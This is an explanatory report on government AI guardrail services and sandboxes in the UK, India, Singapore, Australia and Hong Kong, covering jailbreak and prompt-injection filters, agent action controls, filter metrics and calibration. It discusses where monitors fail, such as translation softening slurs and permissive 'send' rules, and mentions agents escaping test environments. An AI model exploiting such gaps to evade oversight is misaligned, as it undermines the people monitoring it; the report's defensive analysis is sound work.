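# Government AI guardrail toolkits and sandboxes: how they monitor and constrain models, and how far they can be relied on

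## What guardrails, tests and sandboxes do, and why governments offer them

An AI guardrail is software outside an AI model that checks or limits the model's inputs, outputs or actions. Companies sell guardrails and programmers share them for free, but several governments now offer them too, along with tools for testing AI applications before launch and sandboxes for trying them out. India, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Australia and Hong Kong each run at least one such service. The users are mostly developers, such as a ministry team that wants a chatbot, a bank, a start-up, or a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities. The models are mainly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and write replies to what a user types.

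### One message through a public chatbot

GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot that answers questions about British public services using guidance from the government's website. It is a good example because its builders have published how it works, step by step. Most of what follows comes from *GOV.UK Chat*, the transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025, when the chatbot was in a pilot with at most 2,000 users. Some details may have changed since.

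Suppose a user asks GOV.UK Chat how to apply for a UTR, the number that identifies a taxpayer. First, a simple pattern check, which uses no AI, looks for strings that resemble a phone number, an email address or a payment card number. If it finds one, the system rejects the question and tells the user. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the developers' documentation of April 2026, a language model also checks the question for jailbreaks and returns a pass or a fail. Jailbreaks are deliberate attempts to draw out answers that the chatbot should not give. Both checks are filters, which are guardrails that score a text and flag or block it. They are called input filters because they check the user's message, while output filters check the model's reply.

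A router then sorts the question by type: a greeting, a request for advice, or something that the published guidance can answer. The tax question is the last type, so the system searches about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, stored as some 700,000 short pieces, and gives the closest matches to the model. In the pilot this was Claude Sonnet 4, made by the American company Anthropic. The model has instructions to answer only from those pieces and to ignore what it learned in training. The instructions don't guarantee that it will, which is one reason the team measures how closely the answers stick to the source pages.

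Before the user sees an answer, a further call to a language model checks the draft against a numbered list of rules, which cover, for example, personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. The model returns either an all-clear or the numbers of the rules that the draft breaks. The user sees only an answer that passes, with links to its source pages. The system keeps questions, answers and the model's intermediate responses for twelve months, and Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes automated monitoring that flags possible problems for a person to review. Keeping these records doesn't block bad answers, but it lets the team find out later what the filters missed.

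The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried to jailbreak the chatbot, as did security testers in a separate IT health check. Both found it resilient overall but warned that nobody can guarantee that every attempt will fail. DSIT does not report how often the attempts succeeded, so outsiders cannot tell how resilient the chatbot is. In May 2026 the Government Digital Service, which builds it, announced that it was opening the chatbot to all users of the GOV.UK app.

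The example also shows where a developer can intervene. Before launch, the developer can run an evaluation, a repeatable test that gives a model or application tasks and scores the results. The GOV.UK team keeps a set of questions with ideal answers for this. The developer can also filter the system's inputs and outputs, and restrict what it may reach or do. GOV.UK Chat searches only published guidance, excluding the types of document likely to contain personal data, and takes no action on a user's behalf. Isolation, which means running the risky part of a system in a closed environment, matters less for a chatbot that only answers questions but becomes important once a model can run code.

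### Why add a filter to a model with safety training

Companies that make language models already train them to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the model itself, whereas a guardrail is a separate component that filters the model's inputs and outputs. GovTech, Singapore's Government Technology Agency, uses "guardrail" only in this sense in its guidance to developers, and gives practical reasons for using guardrails as well as safety training. The company behind a model may change the model, or its own checks, at any time. A separate filter changes only when its owner changes it, and the owner can test it separately from the model. The team can also replace the model without redoing all its safety work.

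A filter can also catch unsafe content that the model's training failed to prevent. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) shows a conversation in which Singaporean slang and acronyms led a model to produce unsafe content. OpenAI's commercial filter missed it, but the paper's own filter, built for Singapore, flagged it. This is one chosen example and doesn't show how often such cases occur, but it illustrates a weakness in the usual argument for layers. GovTech compares guardrails to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers the holes in the others. This works as long as the holes are in different places, but a model and a filter that both learned mainly from standard English are likely to fail on the same slang.

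Many filters return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The threshold is the score above which the filter flags a text, and a developer can set more than one. In GovTech's illustration, an application logs a text that scores up to 0.33, warns the user between 0.34 and 0.66, and blocks anything higher. The meaning of the score varies by product. Some filters score severity, or how bad the content is. Others score confidence that the content is harmful, in which case half of all texts scoring 0.5 should be harmful. Most machine-learning models do not meet this standard without adjustment, so developers still need to test a threshold on real messages, even if it looks sensible.

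### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter can fail by letting a harmful text through or by flagging a harmless one. Take an invented filter and 100 messages, 10 of them harmful:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless messages | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all texts that are harmful before any filtering, here 10%. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 8 of 17, or about 47%, so more than half of the filter's flags are wrong even though it catches most harmful texts.

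F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the table, F1 is about 59%. This is lower than the ordinary average of 64% because the harmonic mean lies closer to the weaker of the two values, so a filter cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. But F1 doesn't show which of the two is weak, which a developer usually needs to know. GovTech suggests favouring recall in healthcare, where a miss is dangerous, and precision in customer service, where false alarms annoy people. Precision, and therefore F1, also depends on the base rate. If harmful messages become rarer while recall and the false alarm rate stay the same, a larger share of the flags will be wrong.

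Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide here. The filter in the table gets 89 of 100 messages right, while a filter that never flagged anything would get 90. This is a problem for the claim in GovTech's guidance that a guardrail with 95% accuracy in detecting obscene language makes the whole system at least 95% safe. The claim holds if the 95% is recall, and then only for messages like those in the test.

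### Agents and tool calls

In the cases described so far, the worst outcome has been a bad piece of text. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, for example by running code or sending email. GovTech's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) lists its parts: a language model that works out the steps, a memory that carries information from one step to the next, tools, and a goal. To use a tool, the model writes a request, known as a tool call, and an ordinary program around the model carries it out.

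Guardrails for agents can work in that gap between request and execution. A text filter is of limited use there, because a polite email can still go to the wrong person. The surrounding program can instead refuse certain calls whatever their wording. GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* reports such rules for government AI agents in Singapore, which bar them from deleting files or emailing outside recipients and cap the number of recipients.

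### Three things called a sandbox

When an agent needs to run code, a developer can limit the consequences with an isolation sandbox, a closed computing environment that restricts what the code or the agent can reach. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK's AISI, the model under test stays outside the sandbox. A controlling program sends the model's commands into it, so a destructive command damages only a disposable machine.

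A development sandbox is a workspace where developers try out models under restrictions, usually on the data they can use. Australia's GovAI gives federal agencies cloud environments for building prototypes, but the sandbox version allows only synthetic or public data. Keeping real records out reduces what a model can leak, but the model can still behave as badly as it would anywhere else.

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator advises firms or relaxes rules for them. It need not involve special software. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) reports that Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 AI systems that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires every member state to set up or join a sandbox. The original deadline was August 2026, but it is now 2 August 2027, according to the Council of the EU's June 2026 announcement, *Artificial Intelligence*.

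The kinds of sandbox can overlap. The *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA, 2026) describes a Hong Kong scheme that offers financial firms both free computing power in a secure centre and early feedback from their own regulator. A claim that a product "has been through a sandbox" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind.

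### The reasons governments give

The main reason Singapore gives for offering guardrails is language. Everyday speech there mixes English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Gabriel Chua, one of LionGuard 2's developers, argues in GovInsider's *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs* that Western companies' filters fall short on this mix. Of all the stated reasons, this one has the best evidence. Tan and colleagues trained the same type of filter on different data and got an average F1 of 80.3% with comments from Singaporean forums, against 45.3% with public English data sets. India gives a broader reason but no measurements. Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) calls for home-grown governance tools that reflect the country's "unique socio-technical context".

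The second reason is to protect sensitive data. GovTech's *Sentinel*, the page for Singapore's filtering service, says the service protects against leaks of citizens' data, and the Australian limit to synthetic and public data has the same purpose. Governments that provide their own tools can still depend on foreign companies. LionGuard 2 relies on OpenAI's software to turn text into numbers before scoring it, and the checks in GOV.UK Chat that use a language model run on Anthropic's models.

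Cost matters most to small developers. Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) presents shared data and models as a way to spare developers from building from scratch, and puts the price of subsidised computing at 65 rupees an hour for each graphics processor, nearly one third of the global average. In Australia, GovAI covers the cost of the platform's infrastructure during the pilot, while agencies pay for what they use. For filters, computing may not be the main expense. Tan and colleagues note that rival filters often need over a million labelled examples, which discourages local versions, while theirs needed 26,207 texts and retrains in under two minutes. A small developer would then lack local texts and reliable labels for them, which a government can collect once and share.

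The last reason is to create a common standard. AISI wants its toolkit to be a standard framework for everyone who evaluates models. It has helped its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the independent evaluators METR and Apollo Research to adopt parts of it. When several testers use the same environment, they can repeat one another's work.

None of these governments takes responsibility for the results. Under GovAI, each agency is responsible for putting suitable guardrails in its applications. The Hong Kong regulators state that admission to their sandbox is not an endorsement, and AIKosh, India's platform for shared AI resources, does not guarantee outcomes.

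### The cases

- AIKosh offers Indian developers a catalogue of twelve tools, from content filters to a program that checks each action an agent attempts.
- Sentinel runs the texts of Singaporean government applications through a set of filters, as a service.
- LionGuard 2 is a single filter for Singapore's mix of languages.
- Litmus, also from Singapore, tests an application's safety before launch.
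- Inspect is AISI's open-source framework for writing and running evaluations of models.
- The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit isolates agents while such a test is running.
- GovAI Hosting gives Australian agencies separate cloud environments for prototypes.
- Hong Kong's GenA.I. Sandbox++ supports trials by financial firms, and HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++* lists 36 projects, with a focus on agents.
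- Singapore's AI Assistant Desk is a suite of tools for overseeing AI agents in government, including a register of their owners and activities that, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers*, GovTech is still developing.

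## India's AIKosh catalogue of guardrail software

AIKosh is the Indian government's website for shared AI resources. IndiaAI, a division of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), runs it under the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024. Most of the site consists of data and models. In February 2026 it held 7,541 datasets and 273 models from 20 sectors, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. *Accessing AI Data*, by the policy institute IMPRI, says that students, researchers and developers can download the data for research, hackathons and India-specific models.

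The site also has a development environment. The menu in AIKosh's *Discover Toolkits* offers a "Model Tryout" for hosted models. It also offers a notebook, where users write code in short blocks and see each block's result beneath it. The guardrails are on a separate toolkits page. Developers have to download them, then install and adjust them in their own applications, whereas Singapore's Sentinel runs filters for developers as a service.

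### The twelve tools and who wrote them

In November 2026, the AIKosh toolkits page listed twelve items. About seven are guardrails, and four others examine a model for bias, weaknesses or the reasons behind its decisions. The twelfth reduces the energy that training uses and is unrelated to safety.

Eight of the twelve are named "Responsible AI Toolkit", with no author listed. They are very probably the toolkit of that name from Infosys, a large Indian IT company, which announced it in February 2025 (AIwire, *Infosys Launches Open-Source Responsible AI Toolkit*). SourcePulse's *Infosys-Responsible-AI-Toolkit by Infosys*, a third-party summary of the code, lists parts for moderation, explainability, fairness and bias, hallucination, privacy, safety and security. These match seven of the eight modules on AIKosh. The eighth is for red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find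 its weaknesses. Infosys also uses the unusual term "FM Moderation", short for the "Foundation Model Moderation" on AIKosh. MeitY knew of the toolkit, as The Morung Express' *Responsible AI* quotes Abhishek Singh, a senior official there, praising it at the launch. Timestamps in the names of the logo files suggest that AIKosh added all eight modules on 23 October 2025.

### The Foundation Model Moderation Layer

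This module sits between an application and a language model and checks the text that passes in each direction. The company's documentation, Infosys' *Moderation Layer*, describes the steps. If a message is not in English, the software detects the language and translates the message, with Google's or Microsoft's service if the developer chooses one. Then a series of input filters runs:

- The jailbreak check computes how similar the message is to a jailbreak.
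- The prompt injection check gives a confidence score that the message contains planted instructions meant to redirect the model.
- The toxicity check scores seven kinds of abuse, such as insults, threats and obscenity.
- The profanity check counts swear words.
- The privacy check looks for the kinds of personal data that the developer has selected, such as passport numbers or Aadhaar numbers, which identify Indian residents.
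- The topic check looks for subjects that the developer has banned, such as explosives or politics.

Most of these checks compare a score or count with a threshold, and each returns a pass or a fail. The model's reply then goes through the same checks, except those for jailbreaks and prompt injection. Additional filters measure how readable and relevant the reply is and check whether the model refused to answer. Infosys also offers checks that send a prepared prompt to a language model instead of using models trained for the task.

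Translating everything into English is an easy way to cover many languages, but the filters then judge the translation, not the original. If the translation softens a slur, the toxicity score is likely to fall too. Infosys describes translation as the first step, so a Hindi message containing an Aadhaar number could reach Google or Microsoft before the privacy check runs. The Secretariat's *'We Have AI At Home', The Future Of India's Sovereign Tech* reports that the company Genloop is taking a different approach by designing its Kavach model to moderate all 22 scheduled languages, those listed in India's constitution, and to tell hate speech from legitimate political or religious expression.

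The documentation gives no recall or false alarm rate for any of the checks, and parts of it are wrong. The entry for an "evaluator check" describes approving requests for elevator inspections, and the entry for a "random noise check" suggests examining elevators for unusual sounds. Both passages read like unedited chatbot output. Developers can't learn from them what the two checks do, although the errors don't prove that the code is bad.

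### The hallucination module

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model makes up and presents as fact. AIKosh says only that its module detects and reduces hallucinations through "reasoning traces and accuracy checks". SourcePulse adds that Infosys's detector is for retrieval-augmented generation, which GOV.UK Chat uses. A detector for such a system can process the question, the retrieved passages and the answer together. Related checks in Infosys's moderation layer score whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question and whether the answer covers everything the user asked.

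The moderation layer also offers chain of verification. In its usual form, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that could expose mistakes in the draft, answers them separately and then corrects the draft. For example, if a chatbot tells a farmer that crop insurance applications close on 31 July, a verification question could ask for the closing date separately, and a different answer would reveal a problem. In Infosys's version, the developer chooses between simple, medium and complex questions.

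This can catch slips, but a model that learned the wrong date will probably give it both times. Comparing the answer with the retrieved passages is safer, although an outdated passage will still support an outdated answer. AIKosh does not report what share of hallucinations its module catches, or the share caught by Sirraya LSD, the other hallucination detector on the page.

### Nishpaksh and its fairness score

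Nishpaksh audits models that make predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and checks whether the predictions differ between groups. It doesn't filter anything. It automates a 2023 standard from the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), an Indian government body, and IndiaAI funded the work. Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal describe three steps in an audit in *Nishpaksh* (2026). First, the user fills in a questionnaire that rates the risk of bias in seven areas, including data and human oversight. Next, the user picks fairness metrics and thresholds that suit the sector. Finally, the tool reads the model's predictions, the true outcomes and sensitive attributes such as sex, computes the metrics and writes a report in TEC's format for certification.

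The developers tried it on COMPAS, a well-known data set about American defendants and whether they reoffended within two years. They trained three simple models, one with a constraint meant to make it fair and two that used race or gender information without any constraint. In the results below, recall and the false alarm rate are defined as they are for a filter, except that a positive prediction takes the place of a flag. Zero means that the two groups fare equally.

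| Difference between the two groups | "Fair" baseline | Race-bias model | Gender-bias model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of favourable predictions | 0.187 | 0.106 | −0.287 |
| Ratio of those rates, minus 1 | 0.753 | 0.368 | −0.699 |
| Recall | 0.226 | 0.094 | −0.368 |
| Average of the gaps in recall and false alarm rate | 0.176 | 0.074 | −0.273 |
| Sum of the absolute gaps in recall and false alarm rate | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.273 |

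The baseline is further from zero than the race-bias model on all five metrics, which contradicts Prakash and colleagues' statement that the baseline is closest to parity. Its first two values imply that about 44% of one group got a favourable prediction, against 25% of the other. They don't say whether the baseline column compares races or sexes, but the baseline isn't fair in either case. The last row has a separate error. By the paper's formulas, the sum of the absolute gaps must be at least twice the size of their average, but here the two are the same size.

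The tool then combines the metrics into a Bias Index for each sensitive attribute, and the indexes into one Fairness Score:

Bias Index = √(mean of (model's value − baseline's value)²)

Fairness Score = 1 − √(mean of the squared Bias Indexes)

The Bias Index measures distance from the baseline model, not from equal treatment. With the figures in the table, the race-bias model scores about 0.20. A model with perfect parity on every metric would score 0.38, which counts as more biased. An organisation that chose an unfair baseline could therefore get a good score for an equally unfair model.

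The test also doesn't cover bias against Indian groups, the main reason for an Indian tool. Prakash and colleagues point to caste, region and economic background as sources of bias in India, but COMPAS contains none of India's groups. Nishpaksh also can't audit a chatbot because it handles only data in tables, as its page at IIIT-Delhi, a technical university, confirms. The TEC standard is limited to tables too. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025) proposes adding tests for images, text and generative AI.

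### ClawGlove and the actions of agents

ClawGlove is a guardrail for agents. Its page on PyPI, a public index of Python software, lists one developer, Navakanth, a data engineer and trainer in Hyderabad. The tool runs the agent in a closed environment that can reach the internet only through a separate program, the sidecar. The sidecar checks each action the agent attempts against a policy file, allows or blocks it, and logs it. It can also quarantine an agent that looks like a threat. In a sample policy, an agent for screenwriting may search, send messages and read the files in its workspace, but may not open stored credentials or run system commands.

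This is a sensible design. Because the sidecar runs outside the agent, it keeps working if the agent crashes. If the sidecar fails, the agent loses its connection and can't continue unsupervised.

There is little evidence, however, that ClawGlove works. It earned the top grade on a benchmark that comes with the tool, and the benchmark's basic test has 25 forbidden and 25 permitted actions. A guardrail that blocks all 25 forbidden actions could still miss up to about 11% of forbidden actions in general, at the 95% confidence level. That figure assumes the 25 are a random sample of what agents will try, but an attacker would look for actions the guardrail misses.

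ClawGlove's main metric, "escape entropy", is also hard to interpret. It measures, in bits, how evenly probability is spread across an agent's possible escape routes. Two equally likely routes give 1 bit. PyPI lists 0.62 bits for ClawGlove in normal operation and more than 1.5 for standard agents. But an agent that escaped by the same route every time would score 0, so a low value doesn't show that the agent is contained.

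Lists of permitted actions also have a limit that better testing would not remove. The sample policy permits every action whose name begins with "send", so that rule alone would not stop an agent from sending something to the wrong recipient. Singapore's limits on agents' emails address this gap. The developer lists two further problems as future work: false information in an agent's memory can mislead it, and an agent can drift from its goal over many steps without breaking any rule.

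### Hosting a tool and vouching for it

The twelve tools had 127 downloads between them in November 2026. The hallucination module accounted for 58 and the moderation layer for three. People had viewed the Nishpaksh page 1,100 times but downloaded the tool only four times.

These numbers are small for a national platform, but they are a weak measure of use. Infosys's toolkit is open source, Nishpaksh is also on GitHub, and ClawGlove is on both GitHub and PyPI. AIKosh doesn't count copies obtained elsewhere. A single download could also serve a company with thousands of users, or go to a student who never runs the program. Still, the low counts suggest that few developers rely on AIKosh to obtain these tools.

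AIKosh hosts tools but doesn't vouch for them. Its listing shows upvotes, downloads and views but no test results, and its disclaimer rules out any guarantee. There appears to be no published test of the eight Responsible AI Toolkit modules as AIKosh hosts them. The available results for Nishpaksh and ClawGlove come from their own developers. The entry for Infosys's toolkit in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* doesn't supply the missing evidence, since it lists no use cases.

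Hosting still has some value, because developers can inspect free code and test it on their own messages. But the page carries the name of the Government of India, which might lead a hurried developer to assume that somebody has checked the tools. A simple, useful check of the moderation layer would run it on labelled messages in several Indian languages, including the mixed Hindi and English that many people type, and report recall and the false alarm rate for each.

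### What the programme promised and delivered

AIKosh's tools relate to a part of the IndiaAI Mission called "Safe and Trusted AI", which funds research projects on responsible AI. It is by far the smallest of the mission's seven parts. Its budget is 20.46 crore rupees (a crore is ten million) out of 10,371.92 crore, or about 0.2%, compared with 44% for computing power, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026).

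By March 2025 the government had selected eight projects, according to a parliamentary reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025), India's upper house. A second call, which opened in December 2024, drew more than 400 proposals. In October 2025 IndiaAI chose five of them, as Press Information Bureau announced:

- Saakshya, a system for detecting deepfakes, from the technology institutes IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras.
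- AI Vishleshak, which detects audio and video deepfakes and forged signatures, from IIT Mandi and the forensic service of Himachal Pradesh.
- A detector for fake voices in real time, from IIT Kharagpur.
- An evaluation of gender bias in language models for agriculture, from Digital Futures Lab and Karya.
- Anvil, a tool for testing the security of generative AI, from Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad.

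Three of the five are about deepfakes. Only Anvil is a general tool for testing the security of language models. SuperKalam (2026), summarising a government release of July 2026, gives a total of 13 approved projects, which matches the sum of the eight and the five. If the 13 projects shared the whole budget equally, each would get less than 1.6 crore rupees.

In mid-2025 Kavita Bhatia, the mission's chief operating officer, said that four responsible-AI tools would arrive on AIKosh between September and December, according to Elets eGov. They would cover machine learning, bias mitigation, risk evaluation and fairness assessment. The eight Responsible AI Toolkit modules appeared in that period, but if they are Infosys's, the company had released them months earlier. Nishpaksh, which IndiaAI funded, seems to have followed on 29 January 2026, about a month late. In November 2026 the toolkits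 page did not list any of the five projects from October 2025 by name. They may still be in development, or their teams may have published them elsewhere.

### Whether voluntary tools are enough

Indian developers are not required to use any of these tools. This fits the India AI Governance Guidelines, which MeitY published in November 2025. According to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), the guidelines set out principles such as accountability and safety, and rely largely on existing laws and sector regulators instead of a new AI law. This approach came under pressure during 2026, partly because of reports that AI agents had broken out of test environments abroad.

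Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told Business Standard that high-risk AI and frontier AI (the most capable models) need binding oversight. He argued that an industry body can agree on benchmarks but can't hold its own members to account. He wants an independent regulator that can demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay a release, while lower-risk applications stay under voluntary standards. He considers this relevant to India now because foreign models may fail on Indian languages and accents or treat people differently by caste and religion.

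Chetan Mangalwedhe, who heads the company TalentiFi-X, disagrees about where the duties should fall. He said India mostly deploys models that others have trained, so a general AI law would burden start-ups that build on foreign models. He would keep the rules for models voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains a frontier model or a deployed system causes systemic harm. But he supports binding rules for uses such as hiring, credit, insurance and public services. Both men accept some binding rules and want independent testing.

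After American technology firms signed a voluntary safety pact with President Trump, experts in Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) argued that India should not copy the pact, because the country's languages, scale and focus on applications call for its own framework. They disagreed on whether voluntary measures would be enough, and many favoured combining them with binding ones.

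AIKosh's record gives some support to the demand for independent testing, because a year after most of its free, voluntary tools appeared, developers still can't look up how well they work. The argument for binding rules is less straightforward, because a law requiring audits would create demand for tools like Nishpaksh but could also give official weight to a flawed score. Somebody would have to develop good tests first. India has an IndiaAI Safety Institute to work on testing and standards, but the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) argued in October that the country still needs such a body.

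The government has moved towards regulation. In July S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said that AI platforms must follow safeguards but that rules should not stifle innovation (Prokerala, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026). On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month, focused on safety and deepfakes (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). Two weeks later he said that AI's risks now warrant a law, although months earlier the government had seen no need for one covering all sectors (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026). The paper did not appear on time, and in early December the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in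 advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

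## Singapore's Sentinel filtering service

Sentinel checks the text entering and leaving the Singapore government's AI applications. GovTech runs it as a shared service, so a ministry team building a chatbot doesn't have to install or train filters, as it would with the software on AIKosh. The application sends text to Sentinel over the network and gets scores back. GovTech's *Features & Roadmap* describes a mix of in-house and third-party filters in one cloud system that many agencies share. An improvement or a fault in a filter can therefore affect all those agencies at once.

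Sentinel is one of the two main tools in a suite called AI Guardian. The other, Litmus, tests applications before launch. According to GovTech's *Governing AI Responsibly* (2026), the test results help an agency work out which guardrails it needs, and Sentinel offers a collection of them. Only public officers and government applications can use Sentinel, but outsiders can download two of its filters, one for harmful content and one for off-topic messages, and run them on their own computers. The guidance that goes with Sentinel, GovTech's *Responsible AI Playbook*, addresses government developers who are eager to launch AI products but worried about the risks.

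### One request, step by step

Suppose a user messages a government chatbot that explains healthcare subsidies. Before the language model receives the message, the application sends the text to Sentinel's /validate endpoint, a web address that accepts text for checking. The request names the filters the developer wants and includes any settings those filters need, such as a description of the chatbot's purpose for the off-topic filter.

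GovTech's *Quick Start* (2024) gives a sample request that runs three filters on a short message that contains no abusive words but resembles a jailbreak. LionGuard, the filter for harmful content, returns 0, the lowest possible score, in every category. PromptGuard, which looks for jailbreaks, returns 0.98, nearly the highest, and the off-topic filter returns 0.29. LionGuard and PromptGuard score the message differently because they check for different things.

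In the sample, Sentinel only returns scores, so the application has to decide what to do, including whether to block the message. *Responsible AI* (2025), from the United Nations Development Programme, instead describes Sentinel as flagging, blocking or modifying harmful replies. Under GovTech's illustrative score bands, the application would block this message because of the 0.98, while the 0.29 alone would only lead to a log entry. A team could also pass doubtful messages to a member of staff. If the message gets through, the model writes a reply, which the application can also send to Sentinel to be checked by the output filters.

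An application also needs a rule for what to do when Sentinel doesn't respond. Letting messages through keeps the chatbot running without Sentinel's filters, while refusing them takes the chatbot down whenever Sentinel is down.

Sentinel's design follows three principles in GovTech's guidance. Filters should be accurate, localised and fast, since every check delays the answer. They should work with any language model. They should also be "actionable and configurable", meaning that teams can respond to a score in several ways and adjust the thresholds themselves. Localisation covers industry as well as language, because an acronym that is common in one industry may mean something else in another. A filter that suits one agency can therefore work badly for another.

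### What the filters look for

GovTech's undated list of Sentinel's filters has five entries:

| Filter | Text it checks | What it looks for | Status in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard | Message and reply | Harmful content, such as hate, harassment or encouragement of self-harm | Available |
| PromptGuard | Message | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Available |
| Off-Topic | Message | Requests unrelated to the application's purpose | Available |
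| Cloak | Message and reply | Personal data, such as names and addresses | Direct connection "coming soon" |
| System-Prompt-Leakage | Reply | Text that reveals the developer's instructions to the model | "Coming soon" |

GovTech's *Overview of Guardrails* explains some of the methods. PromptGuard is a small model with 86 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The off-topic filter compares the message with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. A request for a poem is on topic for a writing assistant but off topic for a chatbot about subsidies. GovTech trained this filter itself because commercial topic filters require each developer to define the unwanted topics or supply examples, and general-purpose classifiers flagged too many valid questions.

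GovTech published two versions of the off-topic filter. One is a bi-encoder, which turns the system prompt and the message into separate lists of numbers and compares them. The other is a cross-encoder, which processes both texts together. Cross-encoders are usually slower but can capture more of the relationship between two texts.

An off-topic filter is hard to train before launch because the chatbot has not yet received any real off-topic messages, and nobody can list every possible one. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) describes using a language model to write a large and varied set of example prompts for training. The filter is then ready at launch, but real users may write differently from the model, so a team should recheck the filter's threshold once it has real messages.

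To detect a leaked system prompt, a filter can count the words that the reply shares with the prompt, or compare the meanings of the two texts. Counting words is simple but could also flag good answers. For example, the subsidy chatbot's answers will name the same schemes as its instructions.

The two filters still marked "coming soon" leave a gap, because GovTech presents protecting citizens' data as a main benefit of Sentinel. Until GovTech connects Cloak directly, developers have to call it separately or use something else, such as the open-source tool Presidio. GovTech also lists hallucination as a risk that Sentinel covers, but none of the five filters checks for it. GovTech may have added filters since it wrote the list.

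### Proof of concept or live service

GovTech's descriptions of Sentinel's status conflict. In December 2024 it called Sentinel a closed beta, warned developers not to connect it to production systems, and promised a production-grade service in 2025. In November 2026 its developer portal still listed Sentinel as a "proof of concept", on a page last updated in May 2025.

Most later evidence suggests that Sentinel is in live use. In August 2025 UNDP reported that agencies were piloting Sentinel and Litmus for a range of public services. Tan and colleagues report that LionGuard 2 has replaced the original LionGuard on AI Guardian, and GovInsider reports that LionGuard 2 runs across internal government systems. In November 2025 GovTech advised agencies to apply Sentinel's filters before going live, which suggests that the service was no longer a prototype.

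The strongest evidence is from April 2026, when Thian's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* described PlatformAI, a government platform for building, testing and deploying AI applications. PlatformAI gives agencies access to approved commercial models with Sentinel's filters included by default. The most likely explanation for the "proof of concept" label is therefore that nobody has updated the page. The default also means that developers can't forget to add the filters. Thian doesn't report which filters are on or whether agencies can change the thresholds.

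Sentinel is in use, but that doesn't show it works well. GovTech promised a benchmarking report on it but does not appear to have published one, so outsiders have no recall or false alarm rate for the service as a whole. According to UNDP, Singapore plans to share Sentinel and Litmus with policymakers around the world through an open platform, so foreign governments would want these figures too.

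### What a score means

A filter's confidence scores are calibrated if they match the real share of harmful texts at each score. A developer can check this by labelling a set of texts and grouping them by score. If 200 texts score around 0.9 and 180 of them are harmful, the filter is calibrated in that range. If only 120 are harmful, the real share is 60% and the filter is overconfident.

Overconfidence seems to be common. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine filters built from language models on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident. One remedy that helped is temperature scaling. The filter's model first computes a raw number, z, and then converts it into a score between 0 and 1. Temperature scaling divides z by a constant, T, before the conversion:

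score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Without scaling, T is 1. A higher T pulls every score towards 0.5, so with T = 2 a score of 0.98 becomes 0.875. The developer picks the T that best fits the labelled texts. Scaling brings the scores closer to real probabilities but keeps the texts in the same order, so the filter gets no better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones. The developer also has to adjust any threshold to match the new scores.

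In the same tests, the filters' reliability varied with the model that wrote the replies. This qualifies GovTech's principle that a filter should work with any model. A team that replaces its model should test the filter again on the new model's replies. The results are a reason to check Sentinel's scores, but they date from 2024 and don't measure how good those scores are now.

Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a developer calibrates a filter on a test set in which half the texts are harmful. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is harmful. If only 1% of texts in live traffic are harmful, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. This assumes that the harmful and harmless texts each resemble those in the test set.

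### Choosing a threshold

Lowering a threshold raises recall, but it also raises the false alarm rate. If the scores are calibrated, a simple rule from decision theory gives the best compromise. The application should flag a text when the expected cost of letting it through is higher than the expected cost of flagging it, which puts the threshold at:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

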